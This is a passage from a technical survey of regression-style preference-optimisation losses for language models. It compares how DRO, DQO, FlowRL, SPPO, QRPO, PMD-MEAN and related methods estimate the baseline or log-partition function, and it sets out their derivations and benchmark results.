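Let π_V be the policy that minimises the loss when the baseline is fixed at some V, and let Δ(x) be the baseline's error, the gap between V(x) and the best baseline for π_V. Their Proposition 1 then limits the error in the log-probability of every response y:

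$$\big|\log\pi_V(y\mid x)-\log\pi^*(y\mid x)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,|\Delta(x)|}{\beta}\;\max_{y'}\left|\frac{\pi_V(y'\mid x)}{\mu(y'\mid x)}-1\right|.$$

The bound multiplies the baseline's error by the mismatch between the policy and the data. If either is zero, π_V is the tilted policy. For V = 0 in the example, the baseline's error is 0.794 and the largest mismatch is 0.787, which gives a bound of 1.25. The largest actual error, on response A, is 0.54. A β of 0.1 would multiply the bound by ten for the same baseline error and mismatch, and the mismatch has no upper limit when the policy favours responses that are rare under μ.

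The best baseline also changes during training. If μ equals π, V^π is the KL-penalised objective J(π), which equals β log Z(x) minus β KL(π‖π*). V therefore reaches β log Z(x) only when π equals the tilted policy π*.

### The same objective as the paired loss

Learning a baseline looks quite different from subtracting one response from another, but with unlimited data they amount to the same thing. Write

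$$\rho(y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The best baseline is the average of ρ under μ. Substituting it into the loss leaves half the variance of ρ. The variance of any quantity is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws of it, so

$$\min_V L(\pi,V)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu}\,\rho(y)\right]=\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(\rho(y)-\rho(y')\right)^2\right].$$

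The difference ρ(y) − ρ(y′) is the reward difference minus β times the difference in log-ratios, so the last expression is a quarter of REBEL's loss with both responses drawn from μ. Richemond and colleagues print a factor of ½ and draw the responses from π, which appears to be a slip. They also note that replacing the reward difference with a preference label gives the IPO loss.

DRO has the same weaknesses because it has the same objective. If the data for the example contain only A and C, the poor policy with log-ratios of −3 and −1 also has zero DRO loss when V = 3. Regression on single responses can determine the overall level of the log-ratios only if something other than the fit to that prompt's own data makes the baseline correct.

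### One response per prompt

The equivalence no longer holds when each prompt has a single response, which is the case DRO was designed for. One number has no variance, so if V can take any value on any prompt, V alone can fit every record. The loss is exactly zero if the policy stays at π_ref and V(x) = r(x, y) for every record. Any other policy fits equally well, with V(x) set to r(x, y) minus β times the log-ratio. Gradient descent would split each residual between V and the policy in proportions determined by the learning rates.

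The method therefore depends on V generalising across prompts. Suppose the dataset has 100 similar questions about programming, each with one answer, and users liked 60 of the answers (reward 1) and disliked the other 40 (reward 0). If V does not distinguish between the questions, it first learns a value near 0.6 for all of them. The policy then learns from residuals of about 0.4 for the liked answers and −0.6 for the disliked ones. If V memorises all 100 rewards, the residuals are zero and the policy learns nothing.

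A baseline can also be too coarse to distinguish between prompts. The first section described two prompts with the same reference probabilities, for which β log Z is 1.027 and 0.295. If V is 0.661 for both, a response with a reward of 1 has a target log-ratio of 0.339 on either prompt. The correct targets are −0.027 for the first prompt and 0.705 for the second, so the coarse baseline credits a response for answering an easy prompt. Richemond and colleagues note that a constant baseline would recover the tilted policy if the correct baseline were the same for all prompts.

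They also tested DRO-P, a variant without the second network. It computes the variance of ρ across a batch in which every record has a different prompt, which amounts to fitting one baseline for the whole batch. DRO-P improved on the starting model but did less well than DRO-V.

### DRO-V against KTO

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO-V with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that also learns from single responses. KTO takes its loss from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. It needs only a good-or-bad label for each response and trains no baseline network.

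The experiments used T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters and the UltraFeedback dataset, with rewards rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For KTO, a response counted as good if its reward was above the batch average. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged pairs of answers to test prompts. DRO-V beat KTO in 63.4 per cent of comparisons with the smaller model and 57.5 per cent with the larger one, with standard deviations of about one percentage point. With the larger model, DRO-V beat the supervised starting model in 81.5 per cent of comparisons, compared with 78.2 per cent for KTO.

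The comparison favours DRO-V in two ways. KTO used only whether each reward was above average, while DRO-V used the full score. KTO also did best at β = 5, the largest of the three values tested, so a larger value might have done better. DRO-V did best at β = 1, with a win rate of 78.9 per cent against the smaller starting model, compared with 70.5 at β = 0.1 and 76.6 at β = 5.

The results are also weak evidence about the hardest case, because several records in the dataset could share a prompt, which would let the baseline average over different responses to it. Raising the baseline's learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0005 increased the win rate slightly, from 76.8 to 79.1 per cent. If the baseline had been memorising individual rewards, faster learning would likely have done more harm, so memorisation was probably not a serious problem here.

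Richemond and colleagues also varied the design of the baseline, using the smaller model and a shorter run of 10,000 steps. The table gives the win rate against the starting model.

| Baseline | Separate network for V | Network shared with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Several values per batch | 76.6 | 55.5 |
| One value per batch | 72.1 | 57.6 |

Letting V vary within the batch added 4.5 points when V had its own network, and this version won 54.9 per cent of direct comparisons with the version that used a single value per batch. Sharing the network had a much larger effect, a loss of 14 to 21 points. The single value ignores all differences between prompts but still achieved most of the gain over the starting model, so on this dataset an accurate estimate of β log Z for each prompt was helpful but not essential.

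### A baseline for every token

DRO treats the whole response as one action, so a single mistake in a long calculation lowers the probability of every step, including the correct ones. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, extended the method, under the name DQO, to give every partial response its own baseline. Let s_h be the prompt plus the tokens written before step h, and let a_h be the next token. The basic loss is

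$$\left(V(s_h)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}-r(s_h,a_h)-V(s_{h+1})\right)^2,$$

with V equal to zero once the response ends. The correct V(s_h) is β times the logarithm of a normalising constant that covers only the ways of continuing the text from s_h. If the response is a single action, the loss reduces to DRO's. For a longer response, adding up the terms inside the brackets cancels every intermediate V and leaves DRO's residual with its sign reversed. DQO therefore asks for a zero at every token where DRO asks only for a zero in total. This does not rule out memorisation. With one response per prompt and a reward only at the end, setting V to the final reward at every token and leaving the policy unchanged still gives zero loss.

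In practice, DQO replaces V(s_{h+1}) with a mixture of that prediction and the rewards and penalties that followed in the recorded response. A parameter λ sets the proportions, and the best results came at λ = 1, which uses only the recorded rewards and penalties. Lowering λ to 0.95 cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 64.5 to 60.2 per cent.

DQO also corrects for old data, because the best baseline under μ differs from the value of the current policy. It weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the model that generated it, and caps this ratio at e (about 2.72).

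Ji and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each training problem and marked them right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved when the model always picks its most likely next token. For AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, it gives the average over 30 sampled answers instead. Rejection sampling means supervised training on the correct responses only. Qwen here is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after extra training on long chains of reasoning.

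| Method | Gemma 7B, GSM8K | Gemma 7B, MATH | Qwen 7B, MATH | Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 17.0 | 58.6 | 14.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 53.6 | 21.7 | 71.4 | 23.1 |
| DPO | 63.5 | 23.2 | 68.2 | 17.4 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 18.6 | 61.3 | 15.6 |
| DRO | 62.9 | 24.6 | 66.9 | 17.0 |
| DQO | 64.5 | 24.9 | 74.2 | 25.3 |

DQO's lead over DRO is small for Gemma and about 7 to 8 points for Qwen, which writes much longer responses. One would expect this pattern if baselines for partial responses help with long reasoning. But DQO also differs from DRO in its weights, and without them in the policy's loss it scored below 59 per cent on GSM8K, worse than DRO. The experiments do not separate the effect of the extra baselines from that of the weights.

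Some direct evidence suggests that the learned V tracks the quality of the reasoning. In one wrong solution to a problem about baseball cards, V stayed between 0.60 and 0.80 while the steps were correct and fell to 0.10 just after the first false equation. It later rose to 0.47, although the solution was still wrong. The solution came from the training data, so training had already fitted V to its outcome.

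### Trajectory balance with fresh responses

A loss of the same form appears in work on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), models that learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. Its name there is trajectory balance:

$$\left(\log Z_\varphi(x)+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

Multiplying the trajectory balance loss by β² and writing V for β log Z_φ gives twice DRO's squared error. However, DRO trains on a fixed dataset, while reinforcement learning with trajectory balance samples several new responses to each prompt from a recent version of the policy.

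Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied this loss to mathematics and programming. They wanted to keep a variety of correct solutions, which PPO and GRPO tend to lose. A small three-layer network maps the model's representation of the prompt to log Z. They used eight responses per prompt and set β to 1/15. They also made three changes to the loss. They divided the log-probabilities by the length of the response, because gradients exploded on responses of up to 8,000 tokens. They weighted responses to correct for small differences between the current policy and the one that generated them. They standardised the rewards within each group of eight. They report average gains on mathematics of 10.0 per cent over GRPO and 5.1 per cent over PPO.

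In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on FlowRL, tested whether the learned log Z contributed to these gains. They replaced the network's output with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.2 per cent with random numbers and 35.6 per cent with the learned network. They concluded that the network contributes little beyond noise.

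This result is less surprising because, when responses come from the current policy, a baseline error does not change the average gradient, apart from the complications that length and weighting introduce. Standardising the rewards also gives every group an average reward of zero, which removes most of what the network could have learned. The random numbers were also small, with a standard deviation of 1, against 15 for the standardised rewards in the loss when β = 1/15. The experiment is good evidence that FlowRL does not need its network, but it has little bearing on DRO, where the responses are old and there may be only one per prompt.

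The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. With random numbers, accuracy rose from 54.5 to 62.7 per cent on AMC 2023 and fell from 31.4 to 26.3 per cent on Minerva, so it is hard to say that the two versions perform equally well.

Liu and colleagues make a stronger case that the network causes instability. In the public logs of a FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps. GRPO's gradients stayed small throughout. FlowRL also failed to converge on two mixture-of-experts models (30 and 235 billion parameters), which activate only some of their parameters for each token.

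Their own method, GFlowRL, replaces the network with the average of r/β minus the log-ratio over the responses to the same prompt. In expectation this average is J(π)/β, so it equals log Z only at the tilted policy. GFlowRL scored 40.9 per cent on the six benchmarks, 5.3 points more than FlowRL. Most of that improvement depended on also limiting the size of large residuals, since GFlowRL scored 37.0 per cent without the limit.

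Dividing by length changes the distribution that either method fits. Liu and colleagues show that when the residual is zero for every response,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(|y|\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z_\varphi(x)\right)\right),$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. If all responses have 1,000 tokens, this is the tilted policy for a β one thousand times smaller, which almost ignores the penalty. If lengths differ, two responses with the same reward can have very different weights. Liu and colleagues regard the distortion as mild because lengths vary little within groups on reasoning problems, and accept it in exchange for stable training.

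Dividing by response length also causes errors in log Z to bias the policy, even with fresh responses. The average of ∇log π/|y| under the policy is the gradient of the average of 1/|y|, and this gradient is not zero in general. Overestimating log Z therefore pushes the policy towards longer responses, and underestimating it pushes the policy towards shorter ones.

### Log Z as a measure of difficulty

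Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, found another use for the learned network. Their method, PACED-RL, replaces π_ref in the trajectory balance loss with π_old, the policy that generated the current batch. For rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward on a prompt is the policy's accuracy p_old(x), and the best log Z for the current policy π satisfies

$$\beta\log Z_\varphi(x)=p_{\text{old}}(x)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

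This is the formula for V^π with both the reference policy and μ set to π_old. The policy changes little in one update, and the KL term stayed below 0.004 in their measurements, so β log Z_φ directly estimates how often the model solves the problem.

This works only because the policy never gets near the tilted policy within one step. With β = 0.05, the value they used, the true β log Z is 0.965 for a prompt with an accuracy of 0.5 and 0.885 for one with an accuracy of 0.1, so it would barely distinguish a moderate problem from a hard one. The network instead learns the average reward under the current policy, which is more useful here.

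PACED-RL uses the estimates to choose which problems to train on. Before each step, it predicts the model's accuracy on every problem in the dataset and picks the problems closest to 0.5, since the model learns little from problems it always or never solves. It also reuses correct responses from earlier steps, choosing those for which the predicted accuracy was furthest from the observed accuracy. Scoring the whole dataset takes about a tenth of a second or less, while a training step takes at least five minutes.

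The correlation between predicted and observed accuracy exceeded 0.5 after about 20 steps. By then, training had used at most 2,560 of the roughly 40,000 problems in the larger dataset, so the network was mostly predicting accuracy on problems it had not seen. DRO's baseline must generalise in this way, although a correlation of 0.5 still leaves large errors on individual prompts.

The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the number of responses generated per step relative to GRPO. LILO generates responses to four times as many problems as it needs and keeps those with accuracy closest to 0.5. MoPPS estimates each problem's difficulty from its past results.

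| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.1 | 37.2 | 1× |
| FlowRL | 27.1 | 36.5 | 1× |
| MoPPS | 30.4 | 38.6 | 1× |
| LILO | 31.2 | 40.1 | 4× |
| PACED-RL | 32.1 | 40.1 | 1× |

FlowRL did worse than GRPO here. Zhu and colleagues found the reverse, but they used different models, training data and response length limits. Kim and colleagues also tested a version of FlowRL that replaces the network with an average over the group of responses, and it learned faster and scored higher than the original. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that a learned log Z is a poor baseline when several fresh responses are available. But a group average can be computed only after the model has generated the responses, so it can't be used to choose the problems.

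Much of PACED-RL's advantage came from reusing old responses. Without this reuse, the smaller model scored 30.2 per cent, slightly less than with MoPPS, which does not need a learned log Z.

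## Computing or approximating the normalising constant

A regression on single responses needs a value for β log Z(x), which does not have to come from a trained network. Developers can estimate it by sampling, replace it with a constant, or change the reward so that Z has a known value. They can also subtract the average reward of a group of responses, as was done for the Kimi models. All of these methods use the same squared-error loss as DRO and differ only in how they obtain the baseline V.

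### Estimating Z from samples

Given n responses from the reference policy with rewards r_1 to r_n, the obvious estimate is

$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(\frac{r_i}{\beta}\right)\right).$$

Matrenok and colleagues work out how many samples it needs when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the estimated Z, as a fraction of Z, is then

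$$\sqrt{\frac{\exp(\sigma^2/\beta^2)-1}{n}}.$$

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 100, so the error is as large as Z until n reaches e^100. Their figure of 10^40 samples comes from this calculation, although e^100 is closer to 10^43.

A smaller sample gives an estimate that is nearly always too low, because V̂ cannot exceed the highest reward in the sample. The correct value in this example is σ²/(2β) = 5, and only about one response in 3.5 million has a reward that high. The best of ten responses typically scores about 1.5. However, the example exaggerates the problem, because a real reward model is unlikely to have the tail of a normal distribution. A normal distribution has no maximum, and the tilted policy in this example would have an average reward ten standard deviations above the reference policy's.

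Bounded rewards are much easier. If r lies between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and 22,026. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference policy answers correctly with probability p, then

$$Z=1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta},$$

and it is enough to estimate p. Suppose p = 0.2 and β = 0.1, so that the correct baseline is 0.839. With eight samples, one correct answer gives an estimate of 0.792 and four give 0.931. Even a large error in p has little effect, because V̂ depends on its logarithm and β multiplies the result. The exception is a sample with no correct answers, which happens 17 per cent of the time. The estimate is then 0, and the wrong answers have a target log-ratio of 0 instead of −8.4.

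Brantley and colleagues built A*-PO on this estimate. They compute V̂ for each prompt from reference samples, then train on one fresh response per prompt from the current policy, whereas GRPO needs a group of responses per prompt. They acknowledge that V̂ is biased, since the logarithm of a noisy mean is too low on average. Training on fresh responses limits the harm, because errors in the baseline V̂ then average out of the gradient.

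A later method, OAPL, drops this protection to save time. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), an older copy of the model generates the responses and also serves as the reference policy, and training replaces the copy only every L steps. Each group of responses is used both for training and to compute V̂. For binary rewards, V̂ converges to the correct baseline as the group grows, provided the copy can solve the problem at all. As β approaches zero, V̂ approaches the highest reward in the group, and as β grows without limit, it approaches the average reward.

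*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) shows that the losses of A*-PO and OAPL, like DRO's, split into the log-probability of each response weighted by r − V and a penalty on the squared log-ratio. Changing the baseline V therefore changes the weights, so training can make a response more likely with one baseline and less likely with another.

### SPPO's constant of one half

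SPPO uses the win rate w(y), the probability that response y beats a response drawn from the current policy π_t, as its reward. With π_t as the reference policy, the tilted policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}=w(y)-\beta\log Z_t(x).$$

Wu and colleagues fit this equation directly by least squares on responses from π_t. They sample K responses per prompt and estimate each response's win rate by comparing it with all K. They could estimate Z_t from further samples, but instead they replace log Z_t with 1/(2β), which they write as η/2. The loss, multiplied by β², is then

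$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\left(w(y)-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2.$$

The constant follows from assuming that a fair coin flip decides, for each pair of responses, which one always wins. As the number of responses grows, every response's win rate approaches ½, so Z_t approaches exp(1/(2β)). Taken literally, this assumption makes all responses equally good, so there is nothing to learn.

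Wu and colleagues also analyse the opposite case, in which the responses have a strict ranking and the better one always wins. Win rates are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

$$\beta\log Z_t=\beta\log\left(\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)\right).$$

This equals 0.54 at β = 1, close to ½, but 0.993 at β = 0.001, the β used in their experiments. They chose ½ partly because human preferences are often inconsistent, and they suggest that developers could tune the constant.

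SPPO's other justification for using ½ is that the constant acts as a baseline, so it need not be exact. This argument is good while the policy is close to π_t, and at β = 0.001 training is unlikely to move the policy far from there. A response with a win rate of 0.6 has a target log-ratio of 100, so its probability would have to grow by a factor of about 10^43. Few responses could reach such a target, since no probability can exceed 1. The residual therefore stays close to w − ½ throughout training, and the loss behaves like a policy gradient that makes above-average responses more likely and the others less likely. Under a strict ranking, a baseline of 0.993 would make more than 99 per cent of responses less likely. SPPO's benchmark results are thus evidence that w − ½ is a useful weight, but they provide little evidence about whether ½ is a good approximation to β log Z.

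Using a value for the constant also lets the loss fix each response's log-ratio, whereas paired losses constrain only the difference between the two. For a single labelled pair, Wu and colleagues write the SPPO loss so that β times the log-ratio has a target of ½ for the preferred response and −½ for the rejected one.

In the 2024 experiments, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, using a third of the prompts in each round. They sampled five responses per prompt and estimated win rates with PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model. They trained only on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

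| Method | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Mistral-7B | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| IPO, Mistral-7B | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| SPPO, Mistral-7B | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B | 22.9 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 |

SPPO was the only method that improved in every round. Its lead over DPO is smaller when it is compared with a public model from the company Snorkel, which was trained with three rounds of DPO and scored 26.4. On Arena-Hard, SPPO raised Mistral's score from 12.6 to 23.3, while Snorkel's model scored 20.7. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after the first round and ended at 7.59. When PairRM itself was the judge, IPO beat SPPO in the final round, which Wu and colleagues attribute to PairRM's preference for long answers.

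Rough estimates of the win rate were good enough. Estimating it against only the two training responses, instead of all five, gave a final AlpacaEval score of 28.3.

### QRPO's exact constant

Matrenok and colleagues observe that Z depends on the responses only through their rewards, so knowing the distribution of the reference policy's rewards on a prompt is enough to calculate it. This distribution is unknown and differs between prompts. QRPO therefore replaces the raw reward with one whose distribution is the same for every prompt.

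The new reward is the quantile of the response among the reference policy's own responses:

$$q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\right].$$

A response that scores at least as well as 90 per cent of the reference policy's responses has a quantile reward of 0.9. If rewards are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, then exactly 30 per cent of the reference policy's responses have a quantile of 0.3 or less, and the same holds for any other percentage. The quantile reward is therefore uniform between 0 and 1 under π_ref, and

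$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right).$$

Z no longer depends on the prompt. At β = 0.1 it is 2,202.5, which gives a baseline of 0.770. Wu and colleagues had derived the same formula for strictly ranked responses. The results match because, if the response with the higher reward always wins, a response's quantile is its win rate against the reference policy.

The offline algorithm has three steps:

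1. For each prompt, sample n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Score each training response and compute the share of the reference responses that score no higher. This share is the estimate of q.
3. Starting from π_ref, minimise the squared difference between q − β log Z and β times the log-ratio. Matrenok and colleagues approximate β log Z by β log β + 1, which is very accurate for β of 0.1 or less.

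Sampling is still necessary, but the error is now much smaller. The estimated quantile has a standard deviation of √(q(1−q)/n), which is at most 0.16 for ten samples. The estimate is also correct on average, even with a single reference response, when it is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. A least-squares fit over many records averages out these errors. By contrast, an estimate of log Z from raw rewards is too low on average, and more training records do not correct this.

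When the training responses came from the reference policy, performance improved steadily as the number of reference responses, n, grew. When they came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were enough, since most training responses beat all the reference ones.

The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for the best model from each method. Magpie-Air contains responses from a model stronger than the two starting models, and UltraFeedback contains weaker ones.

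| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every column, but its lead over SimPO was at most 2.8 points. On the LeetCode problems, QRPO raised the share of test cases passed from 20.9 to 32.7 per cent. SimPO raised it to only 22.3 per cent, and supervised training on correct solutions alone lowered it to 18.8 per cent. QRPO's 2.5-point advantage over DPO is plausible but not large, given standard deviations of 1.0 points for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO.

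An exact constant does not ensure that good training responses become more likely. At the start of training, a response gains probability only if its quantile exceeds the baseline. The top 23 per cent of the reference policy's responses exceed it at β = 0.1, but only the top 1 per cent do at β = 0.001. In one preference dataset, the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1 the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but at β = 0.01 and below both became less likely.

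Matrenok and colleagues obtained their best chat results at β = 0.0003, where nearly every training response loses probability. The model then improves only if the lost probability happens to go to better responses that are not in the data. Models trained this way improved quickly at first and later got much worse. Matrenok and colleagues consider values this small unsuitable for training on many tasks at once.

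The formula for Z also fails when rewards take only a few values. With binary rewards and a probability p of a correct answer, wrong answers have a quantile of 1 − p and correct ones a quantile of 1. At p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the true value of β log Z is 0.931, but the formula gives 0.770. When there are fewer than about ten possible rewards, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of each reward and computing Z from those estimates, but they did not test this.

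The quantile reward has another weakness when the raw reward is binary, and a correct Z would not fix it. The quantiles of correct and wrong answers differ by only p, the model's probability of solving the problem, so the signal almost disappears on hard problems. If p is 1 per cent and β = 0.1, tilting by the quantile reward raises the odds of a correct answer by only about 10 per cent, whereas tilting by the raw reward multiplies them by 22,026.

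Developers can reshape the quantile reward with any function f for which

$$Z=\int_0^1\exp\left(\frac{f(t)}{\beta}\right)dt$$

is finite. With f(t) = log t, the tilted policy matches the distribution that results from sampling 1/β + 1 reference responses and keeping the best, which is 11 responses at β = 0.1. In preliminary tests this version did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

### Using one half when the correct value is 0.770

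Suppose SPPO's win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β = 0.1. The correct baseline is then 0.770, as in QRPO. Using ½ instead makes every target probability 14.8 times its correct value, so the targets sum to 14.8 rather than 1 and no policy can match them all.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, solved this problem for methods that use the average reward as the baseline. The solution also applies to SPPO, because a policy's average win rate against itself is exactly ½. Let R(y) be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. Minimising the squared error subject to the new probabilities summing to 1 gives

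$$\log R(y)=\frac{r(y)-V}{\beta}-\kappa\,R(y),$$

where κ is the same for every response and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each log-ratio falls short of its target by an amount proportional to R(y), so the best responses fall short by the most. In the example, κ is about 1.08. The table compares the ratios.

| Win rate | Tilted policy | Target with V = ½ | Fitted policy with V = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
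| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 12.2 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 148 | 3.48 |

The fitted policy favours responses with high win rates less strongly than the tilted policy does. Its average win rate against the old policy is 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the tilted policy. A response that wins three-quarters of its comparisons becomes more likely under the fitted policy but slightly less likely under the tilted policy.

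These figures assume that the data cover every response. With only a handful of responses per prompt, the model could in principle match all their targets by moving probability away from responses that are not in the data. The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 would then barely constrain the fit, and a response that won every comparison could become up to 148 times as likely.

### The average reward of a group

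For a general reward, the same approach samples several responses from π_t, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and fits each log-ratio to the difference divided by β. Xu and colleagues call this PMD-MEAN, where PMD stands for policy mirror descent, and report that Moonshot AI used it to train Kimi K1.5 and K2. They call the version with the exact constant PMD-PART, after the partition function.

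An identity in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the size of the approximation error. Averaging the equation for the log-ratio over responses from π_t yields

$$\beta\log Z_t(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}[r(x,y)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The average reward is therefore too low unless all responses have the same reward. The error is small if β is large, because the tilted policy then stays close to π_t, but developers usually choose a small β to make faster progress.

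Xu and colleagues calculate what this error does to wrong answers when rewards are binary and π_t answers correctly with probability p. The exact constant multiplies the probability of each wrong answer by

$$\frac{1}{Z_t}\approx\frac{e^{-1/\beta}}{p}.$$

With the average reward as the baseline, wrong answers have a target log-ratio of −p/β, and the fit multiplies their probability by approximately exp(−p/β) when β is much smaller than p. Wrong answers on a hard problem thus lose far less probability. Solving the fit exactly for β = 0.1 gives these results:

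| Accuracy before | Wrong answers multiplied by: exact constant | Wrong answers multiplied by: average reward | Accuracy after: exact constant | Accuracy after: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0045 | 0.75 | 99.6% | 26% |
| 10% | 0.00045 | 0.28 | 99.96% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.00009 | 0.0066 | 99.995% | 99.7% |

Xu and colleagues prove that the fit is also the exact optimum of a different objective, which adds a second penalty to the KL divergence:

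$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)-\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-1\right)^2\right],$$

with λ = κβ². The χ² divergence grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it penalises large increases much more heavily than the KL divergence does. For binary rewards, λ/β approaches p(1 − p) as β approaches zero, so this penalty remains when the KL penalty has almost vanished. In that limit, moving all probability to correct answers costs (1 − p)²/2, which is 0.405 at 10 per cent accuracy and 0.125 at 50 per cent. The extra restraint is therefore strongest on hard problems.

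When samples are few, the slower update has the advantage that one lucky answer changes its targets much less. For example, a group might have 16 responses to a hard problem, with β = 0.1 and each response's baseline computed from the other 15. If none of the 15 is correct, a wrong answer has a target log-ratio of 0 under both methods. If one is correct, the target becomes −0.67 with the average reward and −7.3 with PMD-PART's estimated constant. Xu and colleagues' analysis implies that PMD-PART needs a group size of at least the order of 1/p, where p is the model's success rate on the problem, or about 100 responses when that rate is 1 per cent.

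Their experiments support this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems with 16 responses per prompt, using each large batch of responses for 16 successive updates. PMD-MEAN stayed stable, while PMD-PART was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025. GSPO is a variant of GRPO designed to be more stable on mixture-of-experts models such as the 30B model.

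| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Policy gradient with fresh responses for each update | 18.5 | not tested |
| PMD-MEAN, best β tested | 19.6 | 44.0 |

The comparison with GRPO favours PMD-MEAN because GRPO works best on fresh responses. PMD-MEAN tied with GSPO on the larger model. Its lead over the policy gradient on the smaller model was no larger than the variation between its own settings, which scored 19.6, 17.6 and 19.6 at β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. Its clearest benefit was speed. It matched the policy gradient while taking less than a quarter of the time per token, because generating responses in large batches is much more efficient.

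## Choosing the regression target: labels, win rates or reward scores

The regression target can be preference labels, win rates or reward scores. The choice matters because fitting win rates exactly gives a different tilted policy from fitting Bradley–Terry rewards exactly.

In the three-response example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and each response is compared with responses from the reference policy, the win rates are 0.355, 0.569 and 0.760.

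| Quantity in the exponent | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Bradley–Terry reward | 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Win rate | 1 | 0.427 | 0.317 | 0.256 |
| Win rate | 0.203 | 0.176 | 0.305 | 0.519 |

Most of the difference at β = 1 comes from scale. Two win rates can differ by at most 1, and a smaller β compensates for this limited range. But no value of β makes the two policies identical, because win rates compress large advantages. If C had a reward of 10 instead of 2, its win rate would rise only from 0.76 to 0.90. C's probability under the tilted policy would then be 0.73 using win rates at β = 0.203, and 0.9997 using Bradley–Terry rewards at β = 1.

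### Deriving IPO from a general objective

Azar and colleagues derive IPO from an objective they call ΨPO, which covers both kinds of target:

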